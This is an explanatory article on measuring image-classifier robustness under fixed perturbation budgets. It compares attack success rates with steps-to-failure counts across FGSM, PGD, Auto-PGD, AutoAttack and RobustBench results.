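# Measuring classifier robustness under a fixed perturbation budget: attack success rates and steps to failure

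## Fixed-budget attacks and the two ways of scoring them

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify inputs correctly even when someone has altered them to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal that a change too slight for a person to notice can switch the label these networks give. An input altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record, which switched the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

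A tester measures the weakness by fixing how much each input may change, running an attack program that searches within that limit for a version the classifier gets wrong, and repeating this over a test set. Random noise would be a poor substitute for the search because it can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails on one random draw in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a search aimed at failures may well find it.

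A fixed-budget attack gives two measurements, the share of inputs it flips to a wrong label and the number of steps it needs to flip each one. Researchers disagree about which to report and whether a single fixed budget is the right set-up. Both measurements depend on how the attack works, so this section describes the attack first.

### What the attack may change

The classifier receives each picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right, and an attack succeeds when it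 pushes the margin below zero.

The classic attacks do not work on the margin itself. They work on the loss, the quantity that training drives down, and they drive it up. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, write out in two stages. The softmax function first turns the scores z into probabilities, and the loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the true class y receives:

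pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),  L = −log p(y)

An attack can raise a network's loss considerably without changing the predicted label. The loss is 0.11 when the network gives the true class 90% probability and 2.30 when it gives it 10%. With ten classes, the label is certain to be right if the true class has more than half the probability (a loss under 0.69) and certain to be wrong if it has less than a tenth (a loss over 2.30). In between, the label depends on how the rest of the probability is spread across the other classes.

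Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input instead. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the whole list in one pass.

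Before running an attack, the tester has to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Here, the attacker wants the network to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and knows the network completely, including its weights (a white-box attack). The attacker may move the input x to any x′ within distance ε of x, where ε is the perturbation budget. The tester also has to name the norm that measures this distance, because ε is meaningless without it.

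Most of this work uses the max norm, also written L∞, which measures the largest change to any single value. A max-norm budget of ε lets the attack change every value independently by up to ε, so the allowed region is a box centred on the original image. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the summed squared changes, and its allowed region is a ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budget at 8/255 in the max norm and 0.5 in L2. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, an L2 budget of 0.5 changes each one by only about 2.3/255, but the attack may also change a single value by the full 0.5, which the max-norm budget forbids.

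Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each value up or down by as many as eight levels. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, RobustBench allows 4/255. Croce and colleagues use limits already established in the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the limit. A limit is necessary because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may shift every value by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture uniform grey.

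*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that RobustBench's standard attack has altered that much. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise and because a classifier that fails inside such a small region will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

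### FGSM, BIM and PGD

If the loss were a linear function of the input, the best attack under a max-norm limit would be easy to write down. Changing one value by some amount would add that amount times its gradient entry to the loss, whatever happened to the other values. The attack would therefore move every value by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues treated real networks as if they were linear in this sense, and the result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

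x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient with respect to the input, and sign replaces each entry by +1, −1 or 0. The same paper explains that tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up across inputs. For a linear score with n weights of average size m, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. With ε = 8/255 and 3,072 inputs, the shift is about 96m. The method is exact on a linear model. At a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s.

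Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at x can be a poor guide once the input has moved a full ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore splits the move into small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Each step of this basic iterative method (BIM) moves every value by α, the step size, and then brings any value that has left the allowed region back into it. The paper sets α to one pixel level, and its rule for the number of steps gives ten steps for a budget of eight levels.

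Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π means projection onto the nearest point of the allowed region. The word "descent" is a historical accident, since the method increases the loss by descending on its negative. PGD-k means PGD run for k steps. In practice, PGD differs from BIM in that it usually starts at a random point in the region around the original input, while BIM starts at the input itself. The difference is small enough that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which compared 15 attacks on 16 defended and undefended models, included BIM and left out PGD.

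One PGD step is easiest to follow on the 0–255 scale. The example below uses the settings Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a budget of eight levels and a step size of two. It shows three colour values from an imaginary picture partway through an attack.

| Original value | Allowed range | Value before the step | Gradient entry | After moving by α | After projection and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
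| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | +0.9 | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1 | −0.02 | −1 | 0 |
| 200 | 192 to 208 | 195 | +0.0001 | 197 | 197 |

The attack computes the gradient at the current picture, keeps only the signs, and moves each value two levels in the direction of its sign. The third value moves as far as the first, although its gradient entry is thousands of times smaller. The first value then exceeds its limit of 128, and projection sets it back to 128. The second value falls to −1, which is within eight levels of its original but isn't a valid pixel value, so clipping raises it to 0. Kurakin and colleagues make both corrections in one formula, where the upper limit is the smaller of 255 and the original value plus ε, and the lower limit is the larger of 0 and the original value minus ε. The allowed region stays centred on the original picture. If it moved with the attack, twenty steps of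 two levels could move a value forty levels from its original.

After the step, the tester can run the classifier on the new picture to see whether the label has changed. With these settings, a value needs four steps to get from its original to the edge of its range, so any step count depends on α as well as on the classifier.

### Random starts and restarts

The loss has many local peaks within the region, and the attack's starting point determines which one it climbs. A restart is another run on the same input from a new random point. The tester counts the input as flipped if any run flips it, so restarts can raise the share of flipped inputs but never lower it.

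Extra steps and restarts raise the success rate by varying amounts. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection, budget 0.3) that they had trained on attacked pictures, a defence known as adversarial training. The network was 93.2% accurate against a single run of 40 steps, 91.8% against a single run of 100 steps, 90.4% against twenty runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% against twenty runs of 100 steps. In another experiment, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses were close together, which fits the modest gains. But if an input's highest losses are close to the point where the label changes, nineteen runs can still fail before the twentieth succeeds.

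For a CIFAR-10 model from 2019, by contrast, restarts lowered accuracy more than extra steps did. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an attack of 100 steps without restarts lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from 1,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of a point or two, so the gain from restarts is real but its size is approximate. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gave PGD three random starts per input on models with two designs of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh the parts of its input. The attack flipped more inputs than single runs did on all four datasets, but the design that had looked more vulnerable with single runs still did.

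### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Dong and colleagues give formulas for both of the usual scores. Write C(x) for the classifier's label, A(x) for what the attack turns x into, N for the number of test inputs and M for the number of clean-correct inputs, those that the classifier labels correctly before any attack. The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 when it does not. Then:

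robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1( C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ )

attack success rate = (1/M) · Σ 1( C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ )

Robust accuracy is a fraction of all test inputs. The success rate is a fraction of the clean-correct ones, because an attack deserves no credit for a mistake the classifier was already making (some papers divide differently). As long as the attack never turns a wrong label into a right one, each score follows from the other:

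robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under PGD-20. The attack's success rate on correctly classified images was therefore 1 − 45.8/87.3, or about 47.5%. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 100% would give 54.2%, which includes images the network misclassified before the attack.

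Both scores describe a classifier together with an attack. Croce and colleagues define the robust accuracy of the classifier alone as the fraction of inputs that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of any size, and for these norm limits the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Any actual attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack flips an input's label, the altered picture proves that the classifier can fail on that input, but if it doesn't, the attack may have missed a change that would. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate that a perfect attack would reach.

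### Steps to failure

The other measure looks at the path of the attack as well as its end. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study of PGD-20 on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, defines steps to failure as the first PGD iteration at which the predicted label differs from the true one. The study takes it only over clean-correct inputs. (Durgule numbers the first update as step 0. Counting from 1, as here, adds one to those figures.)

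Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already measured steps to failure in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. They defined κ as the least number of PGD iterations that produces a misclassified version of the input, and used it to estimate, with little computation, the distance between an input and the boundary where the label changes. Each step covers a distance α, so the distance to the boundary is roughly κ × α. Their training method gives more weight to inputs with a low κ.

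A survivor is an input that the classifier still labels correctly when the attack's steps run out, so it has no steps to failure to record. After PGD-20, we know only that a survivor's steps to failure exceed 20. It might fail at step 21, the region might contain no adversarial example, or the attack might have got stuck. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a case where the attack got stuck. Ordinary PGD with a limit of 50 steps nearly stopped raising the loss at step 14 and never caused a misclassification, while a version with momentum and a searched step size kept raising the loss and caused one at step 15.

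Published step counts often include a number for survivors, the inputs that never fail within the budget. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the counter κ increases by one in each of the K rounds that starts with the input still classified correctly, so an input that first fails after the last update and one that never fails both get κ = K. Durgule's histogram for the most robust network has a tall spike at the final step, and much of it consists of survivors rather than inputs that failed late.

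### Ten inputs, worked through

In a hypothetical run of PGD-20 on ten test inputs, the classifier mislabels one input before the attack begins. The attack succeeds on seven others at steps 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 9, and does not succeed on the remaining two within 20 steps.

The classifier labels nine of the ten inputs correctly before the attack, and the attack flips seven of those nine, so the attack success rate is 7/9, or 78%. The classifier is still right on two of the ten, so robust accuracy is 2/10. This equals clean accuracy times the fraction of attacks that fail, 9/10 × 2/9.

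The median steps to failure is 3, the fifth of the nine ordered values for the clean-correct inputs: 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 9, more than 20, more than 20. The two survivors rank last whatever their exact values, so they don't affect the median, but the mean depends on the number assigned to them. If each survivor counts as 20, the mean is 64/9, or about 7.1. If the tester had allowed 100 steps and the same two inputs had survived, counting each as 100 would give a mean of 224/9, or about 24.9, for the same classifier. Leaving the survivors out gives 24/7, or about 3.4, which makes the classifier look weaker because it ignores the inputs that best withstood the attack.

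The median number of steps to failure can be computed only when the attack flips at least half of the clean-correct inputs. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD-20 flipped about 47.5%, so the median is known only to be above 20 steps.

Now let the number of steps vary and ask at each point what share of the clean-correct inputs has already failed.

| Steps allowed | Inputs flipped so far | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
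|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/9 (22%) | 7/10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/9 (33%) | 6/10 |
| 3 to 4 | 5 | 5/9 (56%) | 4/10 |
| 5 to 8 | 6 | 6/9 (67%) | 3/10 |
| 9 to 20 | 7 | 7/9 (78%) | 2/10 |

The success rate, plotted against the number of steps, rises quickly in jumps and stays flat after step 9. Its value at step 20 is the success rate that papers normally report. The size of each jump is the fraction of inputs that first fail at that step. For example, the curve rises by 2/9 at step 1, where two inputs fail, and by 1/9 at step 2. It passes one half at step 3, which is the median number of steps to failure, and ends 2/9 short of 100% because two inputs survive the attack. Readers can get both measures from the full curve, but the success rate alone gives them only one point on it.

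The tester counts an input as flipped from its first wrong label onwards, even if a later step restores the correct label. This is fair because every point on the path lies within the budget. The tester also keeps α the same however many steps the attack may take.

Dong and colleagues plot curves of this kind, with accuracy on the vertical axis, for every model they test. Mądry and colleagues reported two points on such a curve in 2017. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20, which correspond to attack success rates of about 42.7% and 47.5%. PGD-7 therefore achieved roughly nine-tenths as many flips as PGD-20.

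Researchers who follow the worst-case reasoning of Mądry and colleagues would report the highest success rate that any attack within the budget has reached, however many steps it took. Dong and colleagues want the steps reported as well, since a classifier that stays accurate until the hundredth step resists the attack better than one that fails by the tenth, even if both end at zero accuracy. Others would let the budget vary and look for each input's minimum perturbation, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an attack that searches for this minimum.

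## The view that the worst success rate found is the measure

Researchers who report 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 claim that, for 60% of the test pictures, no change within the budget flips the label. One change that does flip it refutes the claim for that picture, whether the attack found it at step 2 or at step 2,000 of its twentieth restart. On this view, the right measure of a classifier is the highest success rate any attack has achieved against it within the budget. The number of steps reflects how much computation the evaluator used, so it belongs in the description of the experiment.

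The threat model also supports this view. A white-box attacker has a copy of the network and can search for as long as necessary before sending anything. The classifier receives only the finished image, which does not show how long the search took.

### The min-max formulation

Mądry and colleagues put the view into a formula. They want training to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

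Here S is the set of allowed changes δ, and E is the average over labelled pictures (x, y). The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can produce, which an attack tries to find. Training carries out the outer minimization. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

The inner maximum depends on the network, the picture and the budget, but not on the number of steps, because PGD only estimates it. If the maximum for a picture is below 0.69, the loss below which the predicted label is certain to be right, no attack within the budget can succeed. But PGD may stop at a lower peak than the maximum, so finding only losses below 0.69 doesn't guarantee that the picture is safe from attack.

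Mądry and colleagues answered this worry by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five pictures. The runs reached different peaks with similar losses. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the region would be, and the loss dipped along the straight line between peaks. The loss therefore seems to have many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so it matters little which one PGD climbs. They conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD does. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only attackers with limited computing power.

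The conjecture has limits, some of which are stated in the paper. The experiments can't rule out an isolated peak much higher than the rest, and they don't cover attacks that work without gradients. Five pictures are also a small sample for a claim about networks in general.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported the worst case from nine attacks on their CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Some attacks used full access to the network, while others used images built on a different network. Accuracy ranged from 86.0% under the weakest attack to 45.8% under the strongest, and the paper's summary gives 46%. The mean over the nine attacks would have been about 64%, but anyone could raise that figure by adding more weak attacks. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy under sixteen attacks ranged from 97.0% to 89.3%, and the summary again gives the lowest figure. (FGSM alone had cut the accuracy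 of an undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.) They also published their code and invited others to attack both networks, so that the figures could fall further.

### Pooling attacks and checking the bound

An attack can miss adversarial examples, but every one it finds is real, so its success rate never exceeds the true fraction of vulnerable inputs. When two success rates are measured on the same network, inputs and budget, the higher is therefore always at least as close to the true fraction, regardless of which attack is better in general. An evaluator can also pool attacks by counting an input as flipped if any of them flips it. The pooled rate is at least as high as the best single rate and still can't exceed the true fraction.

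Pooling attacks finds more failures when the attacks succeed on different inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) pools FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and the C&W attack, which uses the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss. One recent CIFAR-10 defence in its comparison kept 51.07% robust accuracy under the strongest single attack, 49.73% under the pool, and 48.10% under AutoAttack, a standard pool of stronger attacks.

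An evaluator can't tell from an attack alone how far the bound is from the true value. For a few networks, a mathematical proof supplies a bound from the other side by showing that certain pictures have no adversarial example within the budget. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and measured 93.96% with their attacks, so the true value lies within that 0.64-point gap. Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*, a web page that reproduces the RobustBench table as it stood in 2024, includes a CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%. In both cases the attacks succeeded on nearly every picture that has an adversarial example within the budget. But researchers had trained both networks to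 make such proofs possible, and the CIFAR-10 network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Most networks have no useful proof, so the size of their gap is unknown.

### Auto-PGD

Around 2020, each team that proposed a defence also chose the attacks and their settings, and a badly tuned attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein wanted a test that left nothing to tune. Their AutoAttack starts from Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD in which the user sets only the number of steps.

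Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed region. Each update combines three quarters of the new move with a quarter of the previous one, so the attack keeps some of its earlier direction. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

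After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. It explores the region with large steps early on and later searches around the best point with small ones.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of eight levels, the attack starts with a step size of 16 levels. If 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size to eight levels.

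Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD at seven fixed step sizes, giving PGD the same momentum and 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss with either 25 or 1,000 steps. PGD's loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better result. Croce and Hein concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading sign of an attack's strength, since 900 of the steps in PGD-1000 may be useless.

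Auto-PGD's step counts are also hard to interpret. When it is allowed more steps, it explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly but ends higher. The longer run is therefore the stronger attack, but it can take more steps to make the classifier fail on a given image.

### A loss that ignores scale

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. If we multiply all of a network's scores by 100, every label stays the same, but the softmax probability of the true class moves so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. This form of gradient masking leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

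Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR; "logits" is another name for the scores):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The DLR loss is the negative of the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the true class scores 10 and the next two classes score 7 and 4. The DLR loss is then −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5, but the cross-entropy loss drops from about 0.05 to almost zero. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the DLR loss unchanged. The DLR loss is positive only when the predicted label is wrong.

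One CIFAR-10 network from 2019 shows how much the choice of loss can matter. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered pictures and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which made it look very robust. Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss cut its accuracy to 41.16%. Across 43 networks, mean robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD lowered this only to 54.00% with the same loss, but to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

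### Four attacks, any of which can succeed

AutoAttack runs two versions of Auto-PGD and two older attacks with quite different methods.

| Attack | What it does | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss | One run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Auto-PGD on a DLR loss that favours one chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that flips the label | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
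| Square Attack | Tries random changes and looks only at the scores, without gradients | Up to 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the targets there are all nine wrong classes. An input counts as broken if at least one attack changes its predicted class within the budget.

Some attacks succeed on inputs where others fail. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB changed none of the correct predictions, while APGD-CE reduced accuracy to 39.99%, targeted APGD-DLR to 32.34%, and Square Attack to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, yet it was the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested.

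The instructions for RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test, include a small example of the counting. Croce and colleagues run two untargeted Auto-PGD attacks on 50 pictures, of which the network labels 46 correctly. APGD-CE flips 19 of the 46, and APGD-DLR then runs only on the remaining 27 and flips one more. Robust accuracy is 26/50, or 52%, and the success rate is 20/46, or 43%. Skipping pictures that an earlier attack has already flipped saves time and can't change the result.

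It would be hard to count the steps AutoAttack needs to make a classifier mislabel a picture. A picture that withstands APGD-CE may be mislabeled after a targeted run against the seventh class or after a random change on the 3,000th query, and steps and queries aren't comparable units. People who hold the worst-case view don't mind, since they only need to know whether the picture was mislabeled.

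### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent defence papers, not counting those that make random choices while classifying. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks and more than 30 for eight, including an MNIST network with a reported robust accuracy of 64.25% and a measured one of zero.

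AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the defences. The highest robust accuracy reported in the original papers for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced that network's figure to 36.45%. The version of Mądry and colleagues' network in the same comparison fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The newer defence had appeared to be more than 20 points ahead, but the upper bound on its robust accuracy was lower. This is the best practical argument for the worst-case view, because weak attacks had overstated the two networks' robustness by very different amounts.

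Mądry and colleagues' conjecture held up reasonably well for their own networks, since three years of better attacks lowered robust accuracy by only a few points. Their MNIST network fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, and nearly all of that drop came from Square Attack, which the conjecture doesn't cover because the attack doesn't use gradients. For many of the other defences, running PGD on the cross-entropy loss was a poor way to find the worst case.

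In the one exception, the original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. The original evaluation used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per picture. Its figure is the tighter bound by 0.03 points, so on the worst-case view it should be kept, regardless of how many steps it took.

### RobustBench and the current records

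Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. RobustBench follows the same logic. Croce and colleagues want to list the lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack has produced for each network, and they invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular defence. To be listed, a network must generally have non-zero gradients, classify without randomness, and run no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder.

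Responses to the invitation have changed the table. In the 2024 copy on Carlini's page, one CIFAR-10 network had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. It was built on top of an older network, and adversarial images made for that older network lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, which put it twelfth. The network that AutoAttack had cut to 18.50% fell further, to 7.40%, under Square Attack with 30 restarts.

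These are the top entries in the current version of RobustBench's software package. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The success rates follow from the two accuracies.

| Test | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, max norm | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, L2 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, max norm | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
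| ImageNet | 4/255, max norm | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |

The leading CIFAR-10 networks date from 2023 and 2024 but still held their places in 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leaders for the max-norm tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey published a month later, compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench networks with that of ordinary ones. It ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 under the max-norm, with 75.28% robust accuracy, whereas RobustBench ranks it second, with 73.10%. Bunzel used the AutoAttack result alone, while RobustBench gives the lowest known figure. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the same network's robust accuracy at the same budget, so the lower one is the better estimate, and MeanSparse comes second.

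The example also shows the view's main weakness, which is that the worst result found depends on how hard people have looked and how well their tools work. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a comparison of 102 attacks, graded by how close each came to the pooled best result over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They found that such differences often came from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. An evaluator who used the weaker version could report a much higher robust accuracy while truthfully naming the attack as Auto-PGD.

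Attacks that need less computation make it easier to search thoroughly for failures. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, presented at the European neural-network conference ESANN in April 2026) describes a hybrid attack that initialises Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and then switches to the DLR loss. The best version adds a few early steps that push each picture away from its tenth-ranked class until the choice of that class stabilises. It needs one run per picture, whereas the targeted attack needs one for every target class.

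On a large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the hybrid left 70.74% robust accuracy after 1,372 seconds on one graphics processor, while targeted Auto-PGD left 70.73% after 9,897 seconds. The results differ by one picture in 10,000, and the hybrid took about a seventh of the time. The gap was wider on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the hybrid left 64.72% and the targeted attack left 64.02%, so an evaluator who wants the tightest bound should still run both. But because the running time on CIFAR-10 changed so much while the classifier stayed the same, holders of this view count running time as a property of the attack.

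## The view that steps to failure add information

The worst-case success rate can't distinguish between two defences that a strong attack reduces to zero accuracy. It is 100% for both, even if one misclassified every input after the first step and the other still classified most of them correctly after fifty. Researchers who want step counts reported accept the success rate as the test of whether an attacker can break a defence, but they object that reporting it alone leaves out information the tester already has. PGD runs the network on every intermediate image anyway, so recording the step at which each label changes takes almost no extra computation.

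### Accuracy against attack strength

Dong and colleagues call the missing property resistance, and it distinguishes their defence that lasts 100 iterations from the one that lasts 10. To show it, they fix the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and plot accuracy against attack strength, measured as the number of iterations or, for attacks that use only the network's outputs, the number of queries.

They found that the ranking of two defences against the same attack can change with the number of iterations, and they advise researchers to publish curves as the main result. But the reversal they describe in most detail occurs when the perturbation budget grows.

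FGSM and BIM measure each network's accuracy after one attack step and after several. FGSM uses the whole budget in its one step, so its result isn't the first point on BIM's curve, but it shows how much accuracy a network loses when the attack uses a single gradient.

| CIFAR-10 network | Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 1 step | BIM, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | None | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
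| DeepDefense | Training that penalises small minimum perturbations | 79.7% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| ADP | Three networks trained to make diverse predictions | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| PGD-AT | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| TRADES | A variant of adversarial training | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

ResNet-56, which is undefended, and DeepDefense are a real example of two networks that both end at zero accuracy. In one step, FGSM flipped 77% of the pictures that ResNet-56 had labelled correctly and 88% of those that DeepDefense had. The final accuracies don't show this difference, which may be due to architecture, since DeepDefense is a five-layer network.

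ADP and PGD-AT show the danger of relying on the early reading. They tie at 56.0% after one step but are 36 points apart after 20. In this case, the 20-step figure is enough to show that PGD-AT is more robust, and the one-step figure adds only that ADP looked equally robust at first.

### Counting steps to detect altered inputs

The best evidence that step counts carry information comes from using them to detect adversarial inputs rather than to measure robustness. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) attack every input that a classifier receives and count the iterations until its label changes. If the label changes quickly, they reject the input as adversarial.

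Training pushes ordinary pictures away from the boundary between classes. Most attacks search for a small change, so they tend to stop just after crossing the boundary, and a second attack can easily push the picture back. Zhao and colleagues first checked this with CLEVER, a statistical estimate of an input's minimum perturbation. On MNIST, the average score was 3.56 for ordinary pictures and 0.026 for pictures altered by BIM. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.385 and 0.033.

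CLEVER took about 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 per CIFAR-10 image on one GPU, which is far too slow for a filter. Attack time was quicker to measure but varied with the load on the machine, so the study used the number of iterations instead. It used four attacks, including BIM and JSMA, which alters as few pixels as possible.

Their simpler detector needs only ordinary pictures. It attacks 1,000 of them, works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the iteration counts, and gives each new input with count n a score:

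z = (n − μ) / σ

The first detector rejects the input if z is below −1.28, a threshold that wrongly rejects about 10% of ordinary pictures if the counts follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the method transforms them first. A second detector compares the input's count with those of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial pictures and classifies the input by a vote among the 100 nearest.

In a comparison with an earlier detector, Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds to match its accuracy on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. These are the results when BIM does the counting:

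| Dataset | Mean queries, adversarial inputs | Mean queries, ordinary inputs | Adversarial inputs caught | Ordinary inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 148 | 99.8% | at least 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 65 | 93.0% | at least 74.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 95.2% | 89.6% |

The gap in counts is large on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 detector may reject up to a quarter of legitimate pictures. Performance also depends on which attack made the adversarial input. On one CIFAR-10 network, the chance that BIM's count ranked an adversarial picture as more suspicious than an ordinary one was 99.8% for the C&W attack but 71.2% for FGSM. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the network's accuracy of 80.3%, which made ordinary pictures easy to flip too. On a better network, the FGSM figure was 89.9%.

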